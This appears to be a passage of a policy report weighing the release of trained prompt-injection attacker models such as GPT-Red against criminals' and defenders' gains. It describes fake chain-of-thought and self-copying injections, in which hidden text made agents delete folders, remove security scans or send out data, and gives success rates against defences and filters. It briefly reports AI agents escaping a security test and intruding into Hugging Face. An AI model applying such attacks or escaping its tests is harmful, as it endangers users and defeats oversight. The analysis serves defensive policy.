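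Still, the saving could matter. Training an attacker against a commercial model means sending that model thousands of failed attacks, and the company may notice and close the account. (The providers' checks evidently did not prevent this study, and the researchers say they followed the terms of use.) The method also needs suitable practice targets. If a company retires or repairs one of them, people who have only the code must find a replacement, and a poor choice can leave them with an attacker that barely works. The weights already contain what the attacker learned from those targets.

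Outsiders have much less to work from if they try to reproduce GPT-Red than if they try to reproduce the university attacker, and they cannot download GPT-Red's starting model, GPT-5.5. Publishing GPT-Red's weights would therefore add far more to what is already public than publishing the university attacker's weights.

### What copying costs

In the PISmith paper, Yin and colleagues used 15,000 queries to train an attacker against one target, a version of Meta-SecAlign with 8 billion weights, and another 17,000 to test it on 1,700 cases. Search procedures needed between 74,460 and 194,140 queries for the same cases and succeeded far less often. Compared with the two search procedures that used the fewest queries, the trained attacker would make up for its training queries after roughly 400 to 450 cases. That would help a criminal who writes to thousands of people, but it might not help one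 who wants to hijack a single agent.

These counts do not show how much the work in *Climbing the Hill* cost. Its targets were commercial models, and each attempt involved an agent working through a task of several steps, which costs more than answering a question about a document. The paper reports no total for queries, computing power or money, so any dollar figure would be a guess.

The paper does contain some indirect evidence. Testing the attacker against GPT-5.6 Sol took 5,600 agent runs, ten for each of the 560 cases. The team could afford those runs but not training against Sol, which it describes as considerably more expensive to query than Terra. A university group can evidently afford this kind of training against the smaller models, and a criminal organisation with more money might be able to afford it against Sol, the strongest one.

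### Whether the copy is as strong as GPT-Red

Outsiders cannot compare the two attackers directly while OpenAI withholds GPT-Red, nor can they tell from the published success rates which is better. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6, and the university attacker succeeded in 2.9% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks were different, and the university attacker, unlike GPT-Red, wrote its ten attempts without learning how any of them had gone. GPT-5.6 was also trained on GPT-Red's attacks, which should make GPT-Red look weaker against it.

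GPT-Red can do more kinds of work than the university attacker, such as writing programs that generate attacks. The university attacker writes text for a given place in an agent's inputs. If OpenAI trained Luna and Terra against GPT-Red, as it did GPT-5.6 Sol, the smaller university attacker found weaknesses that this training had not removed. That would be an unwelcome result for OpenAI's defences, but GPT-Red might find the same weaknesses if OpenAI used it to attack those models.

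The tests in *Climbing the Hill* were also easier for the attacker than real attacks would be. Yin and colleagues ran everything in sandboxes (closed simulations) with invented goals and no real users. They did not test finished products, which may have added monitors or ask the user to confirm a payment. The attacker also received the user's exact request each time, whereas a criminal who emails a stranger usually has to guess what that person will ask an agent to do. GPT-Red typically saw the user's latest message too, so its results have a similar weakness. Letting the target reason for longer helped only slightly, with ASR@10 against Terra falling from 48.4% at low reasoning effort to 43.6% at high.

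Choquette-Choo may therefore still be right that nobody can easily build GPT-Red's equal. Even the university team's attacker took a year of published research to draw on, including its members' own method, and the obvious ways of preparing it failed. But criminals only need an attacker that works on some agent with access to money or private data, and developers may well choose smaller models for such agents because they cost less. Withholding GPT-Red now protects people less than OpenAI's claim suggests when an agent runs on one of those smaller models, though it may still protect them a good deal when the agent runs on GPT-5.6 Sol or something stronger.

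### Attacks from models with no attack training

Some attackers may not need to train a model. In the GPT-Red paper, GPT-5.5, with no attack training, outperformed human red-teamers once it could query the target. Some of that advantage came from OpenAI's tools, which could show the attacker everything the target did, scores from other models that judged the attack and, often, the probabilities the target assigned to its words. An ordinary customer would see less. A public model may also refuse to write attacks. For another experiment, OpenAI used an internal "helpful-only" model, trained without the usual refusals.

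In the PISmith paper, Yin and colleagues tested a much weaker general model, the 4-billion-weight model from which they trained their attacker. They gave it a list of known attack strategies and let it revise its injections after seeing how the defence responded. Without any attack training, it got past seven common defences between 45% and 98% of the time. The trained version managed 63% to 100% with ten attempts. Against the more robust Meta-SecAlign, though, the untrained model succeeded 21% of the time and the trained one essentially always. A release would therefore add little for a criminal whose target has a weak defence, because a small free model and repeated revision already work there.

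On the harder AgentDyn tests, the same small model almost never succeeded without training. *Climbing the Hill* did not test a larger untrained model, which might succeed often enough at the start to avoid the cold-start problem. In the PISmith paper, Yin and colleagues expect larger open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, to make better attackers, but they have not tested this.

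General models can also help to develop attack methods. Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol propose and test improvements to an existing attack over 50 rounds. The attack was already among the best available, but it works only on models whose weights the attacker has. The version they selected succeeded on three of the six examples used to develop it. On 200 new cases against a model with the researchers' own defence, it reached a 50% success rate, using about three times as much computing power as it needed against the same model without the defence. It needed at most about 6 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per case, which a single modern data-centre processor can do in a few minutes. People chose the starting attack and designed the procedure, so Sol did not replace the researchers. But it did work that would otherwise have taken specialist skill, and outsiders can pay to use it.

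## What would a released attacker add to criminals' means?

Without a released attacker model, criminals would still have example attacks, training code and capable general models. Marginal uplift is what the release would add to these. It might let an attack succeed that would otherwise fail, or make a working attack cheaper, but it would help only with the parts of the crime that an attacker model can do.

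### Which stages of an attack become easier

An attack for profit has roughly five stages. The criminal chooses victims, places text where their agents will read it, writes an injection that works, gets data or money out, and tries to avoid detection.

GPT-Red was trained mainly to write injections. Wallace and colleagues' training program chose the scenario, the attacker's goal and where the injection went. GPT-Red could change either a single tool response, such as one search result, or a few unimportant files. It usually saw the original content and the user's latest message before writing. A criminal who attacks strangers has to do all of that preparation alone.

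A criminal choosing victims must find people or companies whose agents can reach money or data that can be sold, and guess what those agents will be doing when they read the injection. An attacker model trained on prepared scenarios is not trained to do either. A general chatbot could help with the research, but criminals already have chatbots.

How hard it is to place an injection depends on the channel. An attacker needs only an address to send an email, but a web page works only if the agent visits it. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes SalesBleed, a set of three flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce that the security firm Zenity Labs disclosed in September 2026. An outsider could put an injection in a company's sales enquiry form, hijack the agent that processed it and steal customer records without anyone clicking on anything. Salesforce had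 fixed the flaws by August. An attacker model doesn't give criminals access to any of these channels, but some, such as email and public forms, are already open to everyone.

A released attacker would make part of stealing data or money easier. GPT-Red was trained to make agents send out simulated private data, run untrusted code and delete directories, so its injections can handle the steps of a theft that the agent carries out. The criminal still needs a server to receive the data, a buyer or a bank account, and a way to hide where the money went. If the product asks the user to confirm each payment, the injection also has to get past the user.

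An attacker model can help criminals evade filters by writing many versions of an injection, since a filter that recognises one may miss the next. In some training scenarios, GPT-Red also had to keep to a length limit or match the format of the tool response it was replacing, which would probably help its text pass for ordinary content. But criminals would still leave records when they send the messages, test them on a live product and move the money.

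### When writing is the hard part

Prompt injections that work against weak agents are easy to write. Antipov (2026), in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*, mentions a test of 11 popular AI agents in which the testers put malicious instructions in ordinary software project files. Ten were vulnerable in at least some scenarios. A criminal who can choose to target agents like these would gain little from a trained attacker.

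Copied attacks can fail against newer models. In *Climbing the Hill*, the standard handwritten attack never worked on five of the six main transfer targets, but the trained attacker worked on all six. A criminal with a good mailing list but only copied attacks would get nothing from those five, and a released attacker could make the operation work.

Writing injections also becomes the bottleneck when a criminal has many different targets. Each company gives its agent its own tools, instructions and documents, so an injection that works at one may fail at the next. A skilled person would have to adapt the text by hand for each company, while a trained attacker model can write a new version in seconds. A criminal with a single valuable target gains less from the model, because spending a week on one injection may be worthwhile.

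Many developers also use filters that scan incoming content for injections, and copied text is the easiest kind to catch. An attacker model is more useful against these filters if its writing is varied. RL-Hammer often settled on one pattern of wording, which a filter could soon learn to recognise. Wallace and colleagues wanted GPT-Red to write different kinds of attack even for the same goal, because varied attacks are more useful to OpenAI for training defences. That variety would also make the attacks harder to filter, and so make GPT-Red more useful to a criminal.

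### What criminals have done so far

Most of the public evidence concerns attempted injections. Google's threat-intelligence researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known types of injection. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the archive provided 2 to 3 billion pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media. According to daily.dev's summary, the researchers mostly found harmless pranks, basic experiments and attempts to manipulate search rankings, along with some attempts to steal data or destroy files.

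Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that Google researchers found websites with commands to delete every file on the user's machine, but judged this simple injection unlikely to succeed. Still, the number of malicious injections they detected rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, it would triple in a year. The figure counts injections on web pages, not how many agents obeyed them or how much money people lost.

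Researchers at the security company Forcepoint also found injections on live web pages by searching for familiar phrases, Help Net Security reports. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found people using injections to get adverts past AI reviewers and to manipulate search results. Getting adverts approved this way offers a way to make money without stealing anything from the agent's user. OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild*, which summarises Unit 42's work, says there was no widespread exploitation.

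At least one reported attack did real damage. In the Clinejection incident, reported in March 2026, someone used prompt injection through GitHub issues, the public bug reports and requests on a software project, to compromise about 4,000 developers' machines. That is far more serious than a prank on a web page, but the number of machines doesn't measure how much money anyone lost.

Researchers' demonstrations, such as SalesBleed and ZombieAgent, belong in a separate category because they show only that an attack is possible, not that a criminal has used it. In ZombieAgent, described in TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, the security firm Radware showed that hidden text in an email could make ChatGPT send private data to an outside server before the user saw anything. OpenAI fixed the problem in December 2025. Cross also treats the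 July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, separately. OpenAI's agents carried it out after escaping from a security test, and no outsider had hijacked them with injected text.

This evidence doesn't establish whether criminals already use trained attackers. It is rarely possible to tell from an injection whether a person or a model wrote it. Searches for known attacks also tend to miss the unfamiliar wording that reinforcement learning can discover, and a web archive contains no private emails or company documents. Google's finding of low sophistication is therefore good evidence about public web pages, but much weaker evidence about attacks aimed at particular companies.

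### How a low success rate can pay

Here is a hypothetical example, with every number invented. A criminal sends $N$ emails. A share $a$ of them reach an agent with useful access, and each injection hijacks such an agent with probability $s$. A share $m$ of the hijacks produce money, averaging $v$ dollars each, and the whole operation costs $C$ dollars. The expected profit is

$$N\,a\,s\,m\,v-C$$

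Suppose a criminal spends $500 to send 100,000 emails, 2% reach a suitable agent, and one hijack in ten pays an average of $1,000. If 1% of the attacks on those 2,000 agents succeed, the criminal hijacks 20, collects from two and makes a profit of $1,500. The break-even success rate is 0.25%, which would look like excellent security in most published tests.

If a released attacker raised the success rate to 5%, the criminal's profit would be $9,500. But the uplift is $8,000 only if the criminal's next best option had a 1% success rate. If the criminal could have used public code to build an attacker with a 4% success rate, the profit without the release would have been $7,500 minus the cost of building it. The release would then have added $2,000 plus that cost.

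The attacker model mainly changes $s$. If developers made agents ask users before every payment, and this cut the share of hijacks that make money from one in ten to one in a hundred, the 5% attacker would bring in $1,000, less than the 1% attacker did before the change. How much a release helps criminals therefore depends partly on safeguards unrelated to the agent's resistance to injections.

### Injections that copy themselves

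The example assumes that the criminal sends every message. In "Self-replicating prompt injections exist", a post of 25 September 2026, OpenAI described injections that could do some of the sending themselves. Such an injection makes an agent carry out the attacker's task and copy the injection to where other agents may read it. OpenAI compared this to a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine.

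OpenAI had found the first of these in June, while training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). The team gave an attacker model the usual kind of goal and also required it to make the target repeat the injection in a public output channel. In the simplest case, a user asked an agent to answer an email and book a session with a personal trainer. Hidden instructions in the email made the agent write its reply in Spanish and quote the whole message, so the reply carried the instructions too.

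Other cases did more damage within the simulation. A false system warning led one agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. Another agent removed a security scan from a software build script. In a test in the messaging program Slack, the attacker split the attack across several messages. Each seemed relevant to the user's task and led the agent to the next, until the agent sent the messages the attacker wanted and reposted the injection.

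CBINEWS reports that a smaller model in the style of GPT-Red, based on GPT-5.4 mini, found the email and file attacks against targets also based on GPT-5.4 mini. In the Slack test, GPT-5.5 running in Codex found the attack, and the target was also GPT-5.5. If the attacking copy had no special attack training, a strong general model can already find this kind of injection, and releasing GPT-Red would add less to criminals' means than the word "worm" suggests. However, the model might refuse to help a member of the public who tried the same thing.

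OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tool calls and no sign of such an attack in a real incident. Cross notes that OpenAI's published examples show a single agent copying the injection, not a chain of agents passing it on.

The idea was also public before OpenAI's post. Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* describes Morris II, a self-copying prompt that researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit tested on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA. They ran the tests in a laboratory, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*. Radware's ZombieAgent could spread in a similar way. The new finding from OpenAI is that an attacker model can find such injections itself once its training rewards them.

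Copying could make a modest improvement in the success rate matter much more. Suppose, again hypothetically, that each copy reaches 30 other agents and that each of them obeys and passes the injection on with probability $s$. Each hijack then leads on average to $30s$ more. At a success rate of 1% that is 0.3, and the chain soon dies out, with an expected total of

$$1+0.3+0.3^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.3}\approx 1.4$$

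hijacks for each one the criminal starts. At 5%, each hijack leads to 1.5 more, and the attack can keep growing until it runs out of vulnerable agents or someone stops it. A fivefold increase in the success rate would then cause far more than five times the harm.

The number of agents each copy reaches matters just as much. The reply in OpenAI's email example went to one recipient, so each step in a chain of such replies could reach at most one new agent. A message in a busy Slack channel might reach hundreds of people, but few of them may have an agent that reads it and is allowed to post.

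OpenAI is now adding self-copying to the goals that GPT-Red trains on, so that future models will face such attacks before release. This should make OpenAI's products safer, but it will also train later versions of GPT-Red to write worms, so their release or theft would be worse than that of the version announced in July. According to Antipov, OpenAI runs its experiments with attacker models in its most protected research clusters.

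### Who would gain most

A ready-made attacker saves novices the most work because they have the least skill. The university attackers are small enough to run on a good home computer. But a novice would probably struggle to retrain one after developers repaired their agents, and would still have to find victims and collect the money. Novices might do more harm if someone sold the attacker as a service that also handled the mailing and the payments.

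An organised group that already runs email fraud would probably gain the most in total. It has mailing lists, hacked websites and people who move money, and may lack only someone who can write injections that work on current models. It could also afford to retrain an attacker for a new target. In the formula above, the group already has a large $N$ and a workable $m$, so any rise in $s$ brings in more money than it would for a novice.

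State agencies can hire researchers and buy computing power, so an attacker model published by a university would probably save them only a little time. GPT-Red would be worth more to them, because OpenAI made it with a very large training run. Spies, unlike thieves, want access to a few particular people without anyone noticing, so they might prefer an attacker that succeeds on the first attempt to one that works cheaply on thousands of strangers.

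### Whether the uplift is small

People who favour release can argue that it would add little to criminals' means. The injections that Google found were crude even though researchers had already published better ones, so criminals don't seem to be held back by a shortage of good methods. Anyone who wants a stronger attack can use public code or a general model. Criminals can also use ordinary fraud, which deceives people directly and doesn't require a victim with a suitable agent.

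Criminals' attacks may also be crude because the better methods take too much skill to use. Running a trained model takes less skill than implementing a method from a paper, and criminals have adopted ready-made hacking tools before. Google expects automation to make attacks cheaper, more frequent and more sophisticated, according to daily.dev. The advantage a released model gives criminals could also last, because OpenAI thinks some attacks on AI browsers will probably persist, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

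Which side is right depends on why criminals have made so little use of good injections. If few agents yet have access to anything worth stealing, a release would change little now and more as people give agents control of payments and private files. But a release could help criminals immediately if they have tried and failed against the better models. Google's figures stop in February 2026, five months before OpenAI announced GPT-Red and seven months before *Climbing the Hill* showed that a small model could hijack robust commercial ones. They are therefore weak evidence of what criminals would do with an attacker of that strength.

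## What would defenders gain from access?

Defenders can use an attacker model to test defences, train agents to resist attacks, and check other companies' claims about their products. A release would help them only if it let them do these things better than they can with what is already public. Many defenders don't need the weights, because code, example attacks or a testing service would work just as well.

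### Testing whether a defence works

Researchers often test a new defence against attacks written before it existed, which can make the defence look stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

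The team chose among four kinds of attack. One used the target's weights to calculate which wording changes would help. Another trained an attacker model with reinforcement learning. A third, a search procedure, had a language model rewrite attacks over many rounds and kept the most promising ones. For the fourth, more than 500 people competed online to write attacks by hand. The table gives the results of the automated attacks. RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, and the other defenses against prompt injection.

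| Defence | How it works | Attack used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on example attacks | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | Search | 96% |
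| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out injections | Search | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters out injections | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |
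| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on example attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |

By contrast, AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta-SecAlign.

The team had more help than most criminals would. It set no tight limit on computing power, and its search procedure had access to each filter's confidence score for detecting an injection. The tests also differed between defences, so the table doesn't rank the defences.

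In their ethics statement, Nasr and colleagues argue that withholding the work would be more dangerous than publishing it, because without capable public tools developers could deploy defences that only appear robust. Their results support publishing findings and methods more than publishing the weights of a trained attacker. The search procedure broke eight of the 12 defences without training an attacker. Where the team used reinforcement learning, it optimised the attacker against the particular defence being tested. On a selected set of scenarios, human competitors together succeeded every time, while search succeeded 69% of the time.

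In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) had to train their own attackers to test a new defence. The defence trains a model to have the same internal activity just before it answers, whether or not the input contains an injection. They compared it with an older method, which trains the model to give the same answer in both cases. On the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks from one benchmark succeeded 29.6% of the time against the new defence and 4.4% against the older one. Trained attackers succeeded 37.0% of the time against the new defence and 57.4% against the older one. A developer who had tested only with that benchmark would have picked the defence that did worse against trained attackers.

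These tests were simple, since the targets had no tools and the attacker only had to make them begin an answer with a particular word, with eight attempts at each case. Even so, it succeeded against undefended models in nearly every case, and on one of the five models neither defence worked well.

Shah and colleagues based their attacker on AutoInject but had some difficulty reproducing its results with its published nonsensical phrases. They switched to handwritten examples, which already worked 82% to 88% of the time on the same targets. The published method was still useful to them, but a finished attacker would have needed retraining before it could fairly test their new defence. They decided to release their own attack tools, reasoning that stronger attacks were already public and that theirs didn't seem to carry over easily to frontier models.

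Defenders who test with a weak attacker can overestimate their defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the SecOPD defence on Qwen3.6-27B with a search procedure that made about 250 attempts per case and succeeded in 30% of 40 cases. The trained attacker from *Climbing the Hill* got past the same defence on the same model in 87.1% of cases, with only ten attempts at each. Both teams used models with 4 billion weights to write the attacks. The tasks differed, which may explain part of the gap, but a researcher who had only the search procedure could easily overestimate SecOPD. Access to the trained attacker's weights could help, because it succeeded without having trained against SecOPD.

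### What GPT-Red did for OpenAI's models

OpenAI has published the most detailed evidence that a trained attacker can make agents safer, and all of it comes from the company's own tests. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many failures on the company's hardest benchmark of direct injections as its best production model from four months earlier. The announcement doesn't give either model's failure rate on that benchmark. It also reports a 0.05% failure rate on GPT-Red's own direct injections. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capabilities and no sign that the model had become safer just by refusing more requests.

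Successive models differ in much more than their attack training, so comparing them can't show how much GPT-Red contributed. The GPT-Red paper has better evidence from a smaller experiment, in which Wallace and colleagues trained a small model against three attackers. One was an ordinary language model that wrote attacks without testing them, and another could test and revise its attacks. The third kept learning as the target improved. Training against the learning attacker increased the target's resistance to unfamiliar direct injections fastest and left it the most robust.

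A developer who wants the same benefit would need to keep training the attacker, which takes code, computing power and practice tasks as well as the weights. The experiment didn't test how useful a trained attacker is without further training. The two attackers that didn't learn had never been trained to attack, so a fixed copy of GPT-Red might do much better than they did.

GPT-5.6 did worse on harder tests with indirect injections. OpenAI trained it on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. OpenAI also excluded some sets of tasks, and all agentic coding, from that training. Across these tests, the model's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Failure rates should be lower in ordinary use, because OpenAI had picked many of the attacks for their strength and some apparent failures came from errors in the tests.

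The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of what OpenAI calls "stronger" injections still succeed, far above the 0.05% rate.

Some of the resistance carried over to human-written attacks. OpenAI had kept a set of these attacks from the 2025 competition out of training. After correcting a scoring error, the team found that GPT-5.6 had resisted all of them. However, people wrote those attacks for older models and never had a chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

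### When a larger collection of attacks gives a weaker defence

An agent that trains against one attacker may learn to recognise that attacker's methods but remain vulnerable to other attackers. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported on research that seemed to show this. In three of four comparisons, agents trained on a larger collection of successful attacks were easier to hijack than agents trained on a smaller one.

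PIPETTE is a study by He and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against two small open-weight models on 560 practice tasks and saved every attack that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained the models on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of correct behaviour. They tested the retrained models on 40 AgentDojo cases, with three kinds of attack that none of the models had trained on.

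The table gives the number of cases, out of 40, in which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent. The last column is for an attacker that He and colleagues designed.

| Agent and type of retraining | After RL-Hammer's attacks | After PISmith's attacks | After PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
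| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

RL-Hammer and PISmith differ greatly only in the first row. In the other three rows, they differ by one or two cases, which could easily be chance. Retraining on PISmith's attacks was probably still better than no retraining. According to Zorz, the researchers chose those 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded on all of them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

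He and colleagues think the attackers kept reusing a few tricks, such as telling the agent that it has already finished the user's task. Both attackers' designs encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, so rephrasing the same trick counts as variety. The researchers therefore sorted the attacks by technique and scored how well the techniques in each collection explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 out of 1, and PISmith's stopped improving early.

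PIPETTE rewards its attacker for finding techniques it hasn't used before. Its variety score reached about 0.60, and its attacks gave the best defence in all four comparisons. It produced the largest collection of the three, with 8,299 attacks against Qwen3-4B, so the amount of data can't explain why the other agents were weaker. Variety is a plausible explanation, but He and colleagues say they haven't shown that it is the only one. A language model gave the variety scores, and nobody has compared them with human judgements.

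Retraining can also make an agent less useful. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-8B's success rate on ordinary tasks with no attack present fell from 40% to 15%. This loss did not occur when He and colleagues used a more elaborate training method that also taught the agent to check whether each action served the user's request.

If He and colleagues are right about variety, publishing thousands of examples from one attacker might help defenders much less than they would expect from so many examples. GPT-Red may be a better source because it trained against many targets. But Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of the finished model's attacks by reading them, and nobody outside OpenAI can measure that variety.

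### How attackers age

Attackers become less useful as developers retrain their models. The attacks that OpenAI saved from GPT-Red's training succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. The methods used to train attackers also become less effective. By September 2026, an attacker trained from scratch with RL-Hammer, a method from October 2025, scored 0% against two GPT-5.6 models on a harder set of tasks.

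As it ages, a published attacker probably loses value for defenders sooner than for criminals. A developer wants to find the weaknesses of its next model, and an old attacker may find few. Criminals can target companies that still run last year's model. Those companies could use the old attacker to test their own agents, but companies that are slow to update may also be slow to test.

A strong attacker model could remain somewhat useful to defenders after its success rate has fallen. He et al. ran PIPETTE for only one round, and they note that the retrained agent was so resistant that a new attacker might have too few successes to learn from in a second. A defender could overcome this cold-start problem by starting from the weights of an attacker that still succeeds occasionally, though a criminal could do the same.

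### Checking a company's claims

OpenAI chose the attacker, the tasks and the scoring for all the GPT-Red results on GPT-5.6. Customers can't repeat the test to check whether the model fails on only one direct injection in 2,000. They also can't run GPT-Red on a rival's model to see how it compares.

Outsiders can still test the model with their own attackers. The university attacker in *Climbing the Hill* hijacked GPT-5.6 Sol far less often than GPT-5.6 Terra. Customers can use that result to choose between the two models, and OpenAI had no part in producing it. But it concerns indirect injections, so it can't be used to check OpenAI's 0.05% figure.

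If OpenAI published GPT-Red's weights, anyone could repeat its tests. The results would be less useful for comparing companies, because OpenAI has named only its own models as targets. A low success rate against Claude might only mean that GPT-Red was never trained against Claude. Companies could also train their agents against the published attacker until it stopped working, and the agents might remain just as vulnerable to other attacks. Nasr and colleagues warn developers against treating automated attacks as a target to beat. Independent testers could avoid much of that problem by keeping the attacker private, so checking claims is a better reason to give a few testers access than to publish the weights.

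### Who needs the weights

Frontier laboratories need a release the least. They have the computing power to train attackers against their own models, and they can inspect how those models work internally. An outside attacker model might find a weakness that their own had missed, but they could often act on a description and a few examples. OpenAI made its models much more resistant to attacks that imitate the models' own reasoning, and rival laboratories could use the published description to train against such attacks. Releasing GPT-Red's weights would also give rivals a retrained version of GPT-5.5, which is a benefit unrelated to safety.

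Smaller developers who train their own models have a stronger case for access, because they can retrain an agent but can't afford to build anything like GPT-Red. Public code already meets part of this need. He and colleagues started their attacker from the same model they wanted to protect, so they didn't need anyone else's weights, and they promise to release their code when the paper is published. Example attacks are a weaker substitute, since many of GPT-Red's failed against models other than the one they were written for. A developer whose agent already resists the public attackers would gain most from the weights of a stronger attacker.

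Companies that build products on someone else's model usually can't retrain it, but they can change what the agent is allowed to do, add filters and ask users to confirm risky actions. To do this, they need to know which attacks work on their product, and a testing service can tell them. OpenAI in effect provided such a service for the vending machine in its office, without releasing GPT-Red's weights. Some companies may not want to show an outsider their product's instructions or data. They would have reason to prefer an attacker they could run themselves, though a small public one might be enough.

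Product makers also need to test whether the agent still does its job, because the attack success rate alone can make a defense look better than it is. In the PIPETTE study, the PromptGuard filter cut the success rate of one type of attack on Qwen3-4B from 46% to 0.24%. But it also cut the share of users' tasks that the agent completed during those attacks from 32% to 16%.

Academics mostly need code, practice tasks and affordable access to targets, because they have to adapt an attacker to each new defence. Weights would help them study what an attacker has learned, or check that they have rebuilt someone else's method correctly. Shah and colleagues might have found out why AutoInject's examples worked poorly for them if they could have run some of the original trained attackers. Small attackers would be enough for much of this work, but academics would need GPT-Red to check OpenAI's results.

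## Do the rules for disclosing software vulnerabilities fit an attacker model?

People who find a security flaw in someone else's software have three options. Under full disclosure, they publish everything immediately. Users can protect themselves straight away and the vendor has a reason to hurry, but criminals learn of the flaw before a repair exists. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder gives the vendor time to write a repair, called a patch, and then publishes. This protects users as long as the vendor doesn't use the time to stall. Under non-disclosure, the finder tells nobody, reasoning that publication would mainly teach criminals, but this works only until someone else finds the flaw.

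*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the usual practice in computer security as publishing flaws, at least after warning any vendor that can patch them. The best-known deadline is the 90 days given to vendors by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. If a vendor releases a patch in that time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the patch. The deadline is seven days if criminals are already exploiting the flaw. In 2025 the team also began naming the affected product about a week after each report, without describing the flaw. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers the vendor's side, including how to receive reports and tell users about a repair, but sets no fixed deadline.

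Studies of software support both threatening to publish a flaw and delaying its publication. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) found that attacks using a flaw increased up to 100,000-fold after the flaw became public.

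### One attack, two discoverers

The fake chain-of-thought attack shows how well these rules suit what an attacker model finds. Many language models write notes to themselves while working on a problem, which researchers call a chain of thought. The attack puts imitation notes into a message or web page, and the model mistakes them for its own earlier reasoning. In MIT Technology Review, Chris Choquette-Choo of OpenAI compared the attack to telling someone that 1+1=3 and that they have already checked it.

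Ye and colleagues found that absurd justifications for a harmful request worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63% of the time). They also tested agents that were summarising a web page that contained a hidden instruction to upload a secret file. A standard injection succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model. With fake reasoning added, it succeeded 56% to 70% of the time on every model.

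Two of these researchers, Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui, first used the attack in a public contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025 to find weaknesses in its open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. The results were out by 23 September, when Holistic AI (2025) announced that it was one of ten winners from over 600 entries. Another entrant published *Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-Based Safety Guardrails* (2025) in October, and Ye and colleagues list that paper among earlier attacks on models' reasoning.

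In July 2026, OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that GPT-Red had found a type of attack its researchers had not seen before. Ye's team then told the magazine that they had come up with a very similar one around the same time. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the team first mentioned theirs in a blog post about the contest. It also updated the GPT-Red paper with a footnote in which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the other team's concurrent discovery but maintain that the attack was new when GPT-Red found it. They give no date, so outsiders can't check who was first.

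For disclosure, it matters more that two teams found the attack independently than which of them was first. To estimate how often this happens with software, Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND Corporation, examined more than 200 exploits for flaws that the software's vendors did not know about. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. If that rate stayed constant, the share found after five years would be

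$$1-(1-0.057)^{5}\approx 25\%$$

Such a low rate favours secrecy, although it leaves out flaws that someone else found and also kept secret.

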